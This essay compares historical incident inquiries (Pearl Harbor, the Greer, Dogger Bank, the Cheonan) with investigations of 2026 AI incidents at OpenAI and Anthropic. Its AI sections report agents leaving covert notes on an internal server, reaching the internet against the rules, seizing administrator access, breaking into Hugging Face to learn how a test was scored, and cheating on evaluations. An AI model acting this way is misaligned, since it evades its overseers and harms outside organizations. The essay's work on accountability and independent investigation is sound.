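Of the Pearl Harbor inquiries, the Roberts Commission saw the least evidence and was the harshest on the two commanders, Kimmel and Short. It heard 127 witnesses and found little fault with officials in Washington. TheCollector's *Was Admiral Husband Kimmel the True Scapegoat of Pearl Harbor?* explains that the commission's report could not discuss codebreaking or high-level decisions there. Readers therefore learned that Kimmel and Short had ignored warnings, but not that other officials had held back more specific ones.

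The secrecy had a good military reason, because American codebreakers were still reading Japanese messages and public discussion might have led Japan to change its codes. In 1944 Marshall privately asked Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, not to raise the matter in the campaign, and Dewey agreed. But the secrecy also protected officials from criticism and made later accusations easier to believe. In the Mises Institute's *Pearl Harbor*, a critical history first published in 1947, the journalist George Morgenstern complains that the government released the Army board's report only after Japan's defeat, and withheld 52 pages for another two and a half months. An innocent government might have done the same, so the delay is weak evidence of a plot.

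The joint committee had six Democrats and four Republicans. All six Democrats and two Republicans signed the main report in U.S. Congress' *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946), although one of the two, Frank Keefe, added his own views. The majority found no evidence that Roosevelt or his cabinet had tricked or provoked Japan into attacking. It criticized the War and Navy Departments for failing to pass on important information, but held that Kimmel and Short should have done more with the warnings they had.

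The other two members, the Republican senators Homer Ferguson and Owen Brewster, put much more of the blame on Washington and named Roosevelt among those who had failed in their duties. They agreed that the commanders in Hawaii could be criticized for concluding that the islands were not in danger. Even these opponents of Roosevelt, who had access to the decoded messages, accused him of failing to act on warnings rather than of welcoming the attack.

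In 1995 Dorn reviewed the case because the officers' families wanted the government to restore the men's wartime ranks. He concluded that many people shared responsibility but both commanders had made errors of judgment, and he recommended against restoring the ranks. He noted that nobody had offered evidence for the conspiracy theories. HistoryNet's *Kimmel, Short, and Pearl Harbor* criticizes his team for taking only five weeks and adding little that was new. In 1999 the Senate sided with the families against the Pentagon's advice (Congressional Record, 1999).

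Much of this argument is about how to divide the blame. American Heritage argues that a superior who withholds information denies a subordinate the chance to do his job. Dorn replied that no commander ever has enough information, and that Kimmel and Short were wrong to rely entirely on Washington. Both points can be true, since Washington's failure to send the bomb plot message does not explain why most of Hawaii's land-based antiaircraft guns had no ammunition beside them.

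### The destroyer *Greer*

There is better evidence that Roosevelt misled the public about an incident three months earlier. On 4 September 1941 the American destroyer *Greer* was carrying mail to Iceland when a British plane reported a German submarine ahead. The ship's log, reproduced in *USS Greer incident (9-4-41)*, shows that the *Greer* found the submarine at 08:20 and stayed with it. At 09:30 the plane dropped four depth charges and then had to return to its base, but the *Greer* announced that it would remain. About two hours after the plane's attack, the submarine fired a torpedo at the destroyer and missed. The *Greer* responded with depth charges, and neither vessel was damaged.

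Roosevelt left most of this out. In his *Radio Speech on the USS Greer Attack* (1941), he said that the ship was sailing toward Iceland in full daylight under an American flag when it "was then and there attacked by a submarine". He said that the submarine had fired first, without warning, intending to sink the ship. He then announced that German and Italian warships entering waters vital to American defense did so "at their own peril", which in practice meant that the Navy would shoot on sight.

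Germany charged that the American destroyer had fired first, according to a United Press story in *Fireside Chat 18*. Of the two vessels, the submarine had fired first, but its crew was underwater with the destroyer following and could easily have thought that the plane's depth charges came from the destroyer. According to the historian Robert Dallek, the Navy had told Roosevelt that it had no positive evidence that the submarine knew the ship's nationality. The public learned about the chase only in October, when Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent a written account to a Senate committee.

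The historian Rauchway, in *Basics of the Greer speech*, thinks that other historians have treated Roosevelt unfairly. He points out that Roosevelt also considered the possibility that the Germans had not identified the ship, and called firing blindly "even more outrageous". This fairly corrects the charge that the whole speech depended on the Germans recognizing the flag. It does not answer the more serious complaint that listeners might not have considered the attack unprovoked if they had known that the *Greer* had followed the submarine for hours while a British plane tried to sink it.

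Roosevelt also had a motive. Winston Churchill told his cabinet in August that the president intended to look for an "incident" that would justify opening hostilities. This is Churchill's version of a private conversation, and he may have exaggerated to encourage his colleagues. Even so, the *Greer* incident fits the definition of a pretext better than Pearl Harbor does. It shows that Roosevelt was willing to slant the facts. It also weakens the case for a plot in Hawaii, because if he could change naval policy over a torpedo that missed, he had no obvious need to sacrifice a fleet.

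### How to find out who knew

Investigators should ask for all earlier warnings about an incident, including those that named the wrong place or predicted events that never happened. If they collect only the warnings that proved right, the incident will always look predictable. To guard against hindsight, they can give the full set of messages, including irrelevant ones, to an analyst who does not know the outcome and ask what the analyst infers from them.

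The next step is to find out who held each warning, and when. A 1946 study of the congressional findings, held in the CIA's files, sorted the intelligence problems into collection, evaluation and dissemination. Collection failed with the naval messages, which nobody decoded in time. Evaluation failed with the bomb plot message, which officials had but misjudged. Dissemination failed when Kimmel knew about the missing carriers but did not tell Short. Saying that "the government knew" is misleading when the office that had a message was not the one that needed it.

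Investigators also need to distinguish failure to act from intent. Overworked offices that rely on one another often fail together, as the National Security Agency's analysts did in August 1964. Kimmel, however, thought two competent departments could not fail repeatedly in the same crisis without political direction. To prove intent, an investigator needs evidence, preferably in records from the time, that someone understood the warning and chose to suppress it. Safford's recollection two years later was a reason to search the files but could not replace them.

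None of these questions gave Congress a reason to wait in December 1941, because thousands of people had seen the attack, Japan had declared war, and its forces were also attacking the Philippines and British territory. What Roosevelt had known mattered afterward, for deciding whom to dismiss and whom to trust.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

An investigator can ask the same questions of an AI developer. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI described several signs that its staff had seen beforehand. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server meant to supply them with software, and had found ways to reach the internet through it.

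| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
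| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server | Incident responders | They shut the server down, withdrew credentials and blocked the known routes; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

Agents found another way out the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the agents' messages to one another mattered. This looks like a failure to share information, because one team had seen the message board in May.

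OpenAI also faced a good deal of noise. The Decoder relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. But noise is a weaker excuse here than it was in 1941, because the discovery of 5 July showed that OpenAI's own server was already compromised, rather than hinting at what an enemy might do. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but restarted the tests within two days.

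Two employees also emailed top executives months before the intrusion to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took every safety report and concern seriously, as 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

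If the account of the emails is accurate, the executives knew about a weakness in monitoring and chose speed. That is a more serious finding than a message lost between two teams, but it does not show that they expected, let alone wanted, their agents to break into another company. An investigator would need the full emails, their dates and the replies, as well as other warnings from the same months. It would be much easier to understand why executives set one warning aside if staff had sent 200 that spring and nearly all had been false alarms than if these were the only two about monitoring.

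METR, an outside evaluator, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities (Fortune, 2026). This was a warning about the model's general behavior, though OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to the other model, which it had not released. Covino and colleagues also mention media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. They suggest that Congress ask what rules the company had for reporting incidents to its leaders, and whether staff followed them.

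The emails and alerts may be as important as the agents' logs. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and Alabama's has subpoenaed it, according to Sabin (2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Governments should also keep records. Anyone reviewing the June restrictions on Fable 5, for example, would need to know what the National Security Agency had warned about beforehand, and whether the officials who acted on Amazon's report had seen those warnings.

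## Who should investigate

In 1898 the United States turned down Spain's offer of a joint inquiry into the sinking of the *Maine*, and the two countries' separate inquiries reached contradictory conclusions. A correct finding is of limited use if the other side has good reason to distrust the investigator, so the choice of investigator matters almost as much as the evidence.

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
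|---|---|---|---|
| The injured party alone | Has the damage and the witnesses | Often suspects someone already | The American court on the *Maine* |
| The accused party alone | Knows its own systems and staff | Gains from a mild finding | Anthropic's first review of its July 2026 incidents |
| Both parties jointly | Each can check the other's evidence | Either can refuse or cause deadlock | Finland's proposal after Mainila, which the Soviet Union rejected |
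| A panel that includes outsiders | Neutral members can break a tie | Takes time to set up and depends on consent | The Dogger Bank commission |
| A standing body | Has staff, rules and powers before the incident | Its government can weaken or abolish it | The US National Transportation Safety Board |

After an AI incident, the developer often investigates first because nobody else knows anything happened. Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking tests on 23 July 2026, found three break-ins the next day and notified the affected organizations on 27 July. The two it was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

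Anthropic later had to correct that review. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it conceded that the models had been reckless and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident. Staff came across more transcripts while gathering material for METR, which led Anthropic to find that incident, so preparing for an outside investigation improved the company's own.

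### The Hague commissions

In 1899, 26 governments at the first Hague Peace Conference agreed that two states that disputed the facts of an incident could set up an international commission of inquiry. Unless they decided otherwise, each side chose two members, and those four chose a fifth. The commission heard both sides and reported only the facts, leaving the two governments free to decide how to respond.

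The delegates made it easy for states to refuse an inquiry. Russia had wanted some inquiries to be compulsory, but smaller states, led by Romania, feared that powerful neighbors would use them as an excuse to interfere. The final text only recommended a commission, and only for disputes involving "neither honor nor vital interests". States promised to supply the commission with information "as fully as they may think possible".

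The *Maine* was probably on some delegates' minds, and textbooks on international disputes often introduce these commissions with it, but this doesn't show that the explosion led to the rule. The conference opened fifteen months after the explosion, Spain and the United States both attended, and Spain had offered to submit the question to impartial experts. But the proposal came from Russia, the convention does not mention the ship, and states had already used mixed commissions for border disputes and claims. The convention might not have helped in 1898 anyway, since the United States could have replied that its honor was at stake.

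A second conference in 1907 added detailed rules on witnesses, site visits and voting. If a member refused to sign the report, the commission had to record the refusal, but the report remained valid.

States have used these commissions only a handful of times, but one case is a useful precedent for checking an accused party's records. In March 1916 the Dutch liner *Tubantia* sank in the North Sea, and the Dutch recovered pieces of a German torpedo from its lifeboats. Germany identified the torpedo but said a submarine had fired it at a British warship ten days earlier and missed. The German navy's records were open to doubt, but a commission with Dutch, German and neutral members could compare them with the torpedo pieces. It concluded in 1922 that a German submarine had torpedoed the liner, but could not say whether the commander had done so knowingly.

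The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Hague conventions, so they could set up a commission for an AI incident without negotiating a new treaty.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its crews mistook British fishing trawlers near the Dogger Bank for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire. The Russians sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and hit some of their own ships. British newspapers demanded revenge, and British cruisers shadowed the fleet down the coast of Spain.

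France was Russia's ally and had recently settled its colonial quarrels with Britain, so it had strong reasons to prevent a war between them. It helped Britain and Russia agree to an inquiry. Russia left several officers behind as witnesses, and Britain let the fleet sail on.

The commission consisted of five admirals. Britain, Russia, France and the United States supplied one each, and those four chose an Austro-Hungarian as the fifth. They met in Paris under the French admiral, François Fournier, heard fishermen and Russian officers, and decided by majority vote. Britain and Russia split the costs. They also gave the commission more power than the 1899 convention provided for, by asking it to decide who was responsible and how much they were to blame.

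The admirals reported on 26 February 1905, four months after the shooting. The majority found that there had been no torpedo boats and that opening fire was "not justifiable". The report recorded the Russian member's disagreement. The commissioners added that their findings did not discredit the Russian commander's military ability or humanity. Russia accepted the outcome and paid about £65,000 in compensation.

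The design of the inquiry helped. Russia could hardly call the panel hostile when its own admiral had sat on it, and the neutral members gave the majority finding more weight than a British finding would have had. The remark about the commander also made the report easier to accept. But both governments wanted to settle, because Russia was already losing one war and Britain had little to gain from joining it. The case is therefore good evidence that a commission can help two governments that want to settle, but much weaker evidence that it can help governments that don't.

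### Mukden and the *Cheonan*

The League of Nations took nearly three months after the Mukden explosion to agree on an inquiry. By then the Japanese army held much of Manchuria. The five commissioners came from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, and Lord Lytton, the British member, led them. One Chinese and one Japanese assessor assisted them. The League had told the commissioners not to interfere with either side's military arrangements.

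Lytton and his colleagues reached Mukden in April 1932, after Japan's allies in Manchuria had proclaimed a new state there, Manchukuo, on 1 March. Japan formally recognized it in September, before the League published the report in October. The report found that the Japanese operations on the night of the explosion "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence". It allowed that the officers on the spot might have thought they were acting in self-defence, and did not say who had set the charge.

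The League's members endorsed the main findings in February 1933 by 42 votes to 1. Japan cast the only vote against, and its delegates walked out and soon announced that Japan would leave the League. The commission's work was careful and its finding was sound. But accepting the finding in October 1932 would have required Japan to abandon a state it had just recognized, which was far harder than withdrawing troops would have been a year earlier.

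The *Cheonan* investigation was much faster. The ship, a South Korean corvette, broke in two near the sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. South Korea assembled about 50 of its own experts and 24 from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. On 20 May they announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. Their best evidence was the rear section of a torpedo. A trawler had dredged it up five days earlier, and it matched a North Korean design.

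North Korea denied responsibility and asked to send its own inspectors. South Korea refused, as the United States had refused Spain. China never endorsed the finding. Russia sent its own experts for about a week but did not publish their conclusions. A South Korean newspaper later printed what it said was a summary, in which the experts favored a mine as the cause. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker, and noted North Korea's denial.

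Most outside specialists accept the torpedo explanation, and China and Russia had political reasons to resist it. But South Korea made the finding easier to reject than it needed to be. Three of the four foreign teams came from its allies or close partners. Sweden, the neutral participant, worked on the cause of the sinking but was not in the separate intelligence group that traced the torpedo to a North Korean submarine. A member nominated by the South Korean opposition argued that the ship had run aground. The defense ministry asked for his removal, and prosecutors charged him with defamation, though the courts eventually acquitted him. He was probably wrong about the ship, but the prosecution made it harder to believe that other members had felt free to disagree.

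A Chinese or Russian member might not have changed the outcome, but a member who had seen all the evidence would have had to give reasons for rejecting it, as the Russian admiral did in 1905.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion resembled a panel of invited guests more than any of these commissions. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe its terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between the end of July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the records.

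OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question. It was a fair one, though its answer might shift some blame away from the models.

OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records the investigators read came from the final week. The agreed scope left out:

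- similar behavior during training since May;
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- how the behavior had arisen, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.

The investigators had to request their records from OpenAI and could not search its systems themselves. Some of the records were incomplete and some were unreliable. The investigators also could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

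The investigators found a way to measure how much they were missing. By their second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, each from one agent. They took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find where each had been written in the transcripts. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI estimated from its own check that they had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The company then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search that the investigators could check. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and probably six more to a particular agent.

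OpenAI deserves credit for responding, but the investigators had a good argument for more data only because they had measured the gap and were ready to publish it. Any investigator who depends on an interested party's files could do the same.

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' written reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. They made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone.

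Wijk and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They had too much material to read, so they relied on AI to search and summarize it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the intrusion. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. A second reading by a model from another developer would have been a useful safeguard. OpenAI could have done this without sending the records to a competitor by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did.

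The other limit was the investigators' relationship with OpenAI. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not have needed to worry about future invitations.

Online critics of the report objected most to its scope, since the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems was arguably the more alarming event. Some thought an inquiry should not be called independent if the company under investigation can redact the text and withhold future access. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended access when the investigators asked, and that the alternative was a report by OpenAI alone.

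The critics are right about the word, but the investigation still produced new information. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it was scored. Many people had assumed the aim was to steal the answers. The public still depends on OpenAI for information about the wider period. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that only the company's own report covered events from before the attack to the days after it, and that it left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. An official can cite the outside report for what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but not to confirm anything else in OpenAI's account.

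### What a company can take back

Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms. For the inquiry into its own four incidents, Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and permission for its staff to share confidential information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would also get access much like an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

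The absence of a veto does not mean that readers see the evidence, as METR's published work on Anthropic makes clear.

| Work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of part of an August 2026 risk report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact anything | Redacted nothing |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, October 2026 | Extensive internal evidence | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

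Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had weaker formal rights in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* than METR had in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but their text was published without redactions, probably because they had seen little that was secret. METR's evaluators saw much more and could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but they had to withhold much of the support for them. They could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. An official can judge from such a statement how much of the finding rests on trust in METR, though the statement cannot replace the evidence.

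Some critics think that trust is misplaced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with such ties to a client could not audit it. The comparison with banks does fail on the most important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The social ties are harder to assess. METR has published findings that embarrassed developers, but few people understand AI systems well enough to investigate them, and many of them know one another.

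### Standing boards

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many other transport accidents. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for fixed terms. No more than three may belong to one party. Investigators can enter an accident site and subpoena records. The board names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone or write regulations, and courts may not use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

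The board also has a workable way to use experts who have a stake in the outcome. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions may supply technical staff to help gather facts, because nobody knows an aircraft better than the company that built it. They may not send lawyers, and they take no part when the board's staff analyze the evidence and decide on the cause. Board members who disagree with a report can publish a separate statement. An AI board could use OpenAI's engineers in the same way, to explain the logs without shaping the conclusion.

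The Cyber Safety Review Board is a less encouraging precedent. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after a series of serious hacks, and its members came from government agencies and technology companies. It had no subpoena power, and critics worried that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review.

Even so, the board publicly faulted Microsoft in its best-known report, published in April 2024. Hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of senior American officials through the company's systems. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also established that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. The company had admitted the mistake to the board in November 2023 but corrected it publicly only the following March, after repeated questions.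 An outside evaluator that needed Microsoft's permission to publish would have had a harder time reporting this.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board before they had finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. A president had created the board by executive order, so another could end it without asking Congress. A board created by Congress is safer, but not fully protected. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board, and President Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025.

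After the 2026 incidents, House Democrats sent letters with a combined 51 signatures to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, as The Next Web reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. As members of the minority party, they cannot compel answers. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged the government to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind. The Stop Rogue AI Act, described in September in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would direct a standards agency to write guidance on deploying AI agents securely. The guidance might prevent some incidents, but it would not establish what happened in those that still occur.

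A congressional committee could investigate an incident. Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a House select committee on AI with its own staff and the power to question witnesses under oath. Such a committee would be suited to questions about what executives knew, but committees tend to divide by party, as the Pearl Harbor inquiry largely did. A permanent technical board, like the agency with access to models' internal workings that Ortega proposed, would be better at reading logs. The board could establish the facts first, and the committee could then use them to question officials and executives.

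A national board still has to specify who investigates the government. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in the world, but it should not be the only body to examine an incident that its own agents caused in 2026.

### What a rival state would let investigators see

It is hard to imagine a government letting foreign investigators copy a leading AI model's weights, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. Logs are almost as sensitive, because they can reveal how a company trains its systems or what an intelligence agency uses them for. If Anthropic removes evidence from a friendly American nonprofit's report because it might help competitors, China and the United States would hardly show more to each other's investigators.

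Rivals do admit one another's investigators when they have agreed on the rules beforehand. No treaty sets such rules for AI, but an annex to the main treaty on civil aviation sets them for air crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the country that built it may send a representative. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing 132 people. American investigators traveled there, and a laboratory in Washington helped to recover data from the damaged recorders. Even so, China had not published a final report three years later.

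Competing companies have also accepted a shared evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. It helps that METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted level from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). But all four companies are American, and they can sue someone who leaks. Two rival governments would need an institution that both trusted, perhaps in a neutral country.

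Partial access could still answer some questions. Suppose agents running on a Chinese company's model have hacked an American hospital, and China says it was an accident. On the first day, the company could publish hashes of its logs and the model so that it could not replace them later without being detected. The hospital could then pick 100 of the intruders' actions at random from its own records and, without telling the company which ones, give only their times to a neutral laboratory. The company would give the laboratory its log for the whole period. If 97 of the times matched entries in the log, the company's agents almost certainly did it and the log was nearly complete. If only 40 matched, either the log had large gaps or someone else was involved too.

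The laboratory could also send prompts to the exact version of the model, on the company's own computers, to see whether it would attack an outside system when given the same test. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for this kind of limited access. A state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment if it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. But no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work between hostile governments.

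These methods are good at establishing what happened and which company's agents did it, but poor at showing whether a government ordered it, because the order might be in a ministry's files or not recorded anywhere. A state that opened its company's logs but refused access to its ministries would prove little about its own innocence. It would still give the other side a reason to take the accident explanation seriously, which Hugging Face's disclosure alone could not have done in July.

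### A checklist of independence

An official who receives a finding can check whether the inquiry was independent by asking five questions. The investigators should be able to answer most of them in writing on the first day.

| Question | Dogger Bank, 1904–05 | *Cheonan*, 2010 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the investigators? | Both parties and two other states; those four members chose a fifth | South Korea, which invited the foreign teams | OpenAI invited them |
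| Who paid? | Both parties, equally | The governments taking part | No fee; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in model access |
| What could they see? | Witnesses from both sides | The wreck, survivors and torpedo parts, but nothing from North Korea | Records that OpenAI supplied, mostly from one week |
| Who controlled publication? | The commission | South Korea | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
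| Could they disagree openly? | Yes; the report recorded the Russian member's view | One member did, and prosecutors charged him | They could disclose the terms, but not the redacted material |

Few inquiries will do well on every question, and some weaknesses matter less than others. An accused company can pay for an investigation, as companies pay their auditors, if it cannot stop or edit the result. It is more serious if one side appoints the investigators, but including a member chosen by the other side can partly make up for this. Lack of access is the hardest to fix, because even honest investigators cannot report evidence they were not allowed to see. Officials should therefore ask investigators for a list of what they requested but did not receive. If the investigators are not free to provide that list, their finding deserves about as much weight as a statement from the party that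 controlled the evidence.

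## How much proof each response needs

Even a good investigation usually leaves some doubt, so a government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be of the facts before acting on them. The law generally sets a lower standard for milder responses.

### Force

Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice treats this as a strict condition and expects the state that used force to prove that it was met. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would almost certainly not qualify, even with perfect proof that a state had ordered it.

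The Court has never settled how strong the proof must be. Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* distinguishes four standards that international courts have used, often without naming them.

| Standard | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Prima facie | Some indication that the claim is true |
| Preponderance | The claim is more likely true than not |
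| Clear and convincing | The claim is substantially more likely true than not |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The claim is virtually indisputable |

In the Nicaragua case, the judges called several pieces of evidence "insufficient" without explaining what would have been enough. The judges in the 2003 Oil Platforms case, which arose from the Iran-Iraq War, did much the same. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms. On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, and four days later the Navy attacked more platforms. The United States blamed Iran for both the missile and the mine. Iran blamed Iraq for the missile and suggested that Iraq might have laid the mine too.

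The American evidence about the missile was thin. Nobody had recovered fragments, and the judges found the satellite images of the supposed launch site unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead, but the Arabic version of his statement left out the missile's direction. The United States also cited shipping publications that blamed Iran. The judges did not know where those publications got their information, and they repeated a warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports from one source are worth no more than that source.

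The evidence about the mine was stronger. Searchers had found other mines in the same area with serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf. It held that the United States had not proved an armed attack by Iran, although it rejected Iran's claim for other reasons.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins voted with the majority but objected in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) that her colleagues had never stated the standard of proof they were applying. She thought the evidence about the mine was "on any test rather weighty", and noted that the judgment had 15 paragraphs on the missile and one on the mines. In earlier cases she found only a general agreement that a more serious charge needs more convincing evidence.

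Some lawyers, notably Mary Ellen O'Connell, want the Court to require "clear and convincing" evidence before a state uses force. Green argues that the standard, whatever it is, should be explicit and the same for every claim of self-defense. He thinks such a standard was slowly emerging until the Court contradicted it in 2005, in a case about Uganda's military intervention in the Congo.

The main objection to a high standard is that it rewards attackers who conceal their role, which is easier with software than with a missile. A government under attack also has only hours to decide, while the judges in the Oil Platforms case had 15 years of argument. These are good reasons to judge a government by what it could have known at the time, but weaker reasons to lower the standard, because a government cannot undo a strike on the wrong country. The evidence for the reported attack of 4 August 1964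 would have failed a "clear and convincing" test that afternoon if anyone had traced it to its sources.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking it. For example, a state might disable servers in a country whose intelligence service was using them for an attack. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility rule out force as a countermeasure and require countermeasures to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

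The articles set no standard of proof. Under the commission's commentary, a state that acts on a wrong assessment of the facts may itself be responsible for breaking the law, even if it sincerely believed that assessment. If the United States had disabled a Chinese laboratory's servers between 16 and 21 July 2026 because it believed China had broken into Hugging Face, it would have owed China reparation once OpenAI admitted responsibility.

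Making the acting state liable for its mistakes encourages caution without requiring a court to define "enough" evidence. But this works only if the injured state can bring a claim, and few such disputes reach a court. Expelling diplomats is lawful even if the accusation is wrong, so a government that is unsure can start there without risking liability.

### Export controls

Export controls have a written standard of proof, at least for the US Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list, and its *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organization is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a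 significant risk of doing so. American courts use similar words for the evidence a police officer needs to stop someone on the street. This standard requires more than a hunch but well below "more likely than not".

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides whom to list. According to BIS, a listed organization can write to the committee to ask for removal. Several departments therefore see the evidence, and someone has to answer the organization's objections.

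In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used a different procedure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He sent an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public notice. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used that power before. The other was a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services, which requires an "unacceptable risk" but doesn't define it numerically.

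Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that none had to. He denied that it was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said it rested on the government's own assessment of what could happen if the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Officials may well have studied the models, but Kessler did not produce an assessment dated before 12 June.

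### Was the June order lawful?

Most of the legal argument was about whether Commerce had the power to issue the order, not whether it had enough evidence. One reason is that Congress, in U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024), exempted export controls from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. A company can still argue that an order goes beyond what the law or the Constitution allows, but getting a judge to weigh the facts behind it is much harder.

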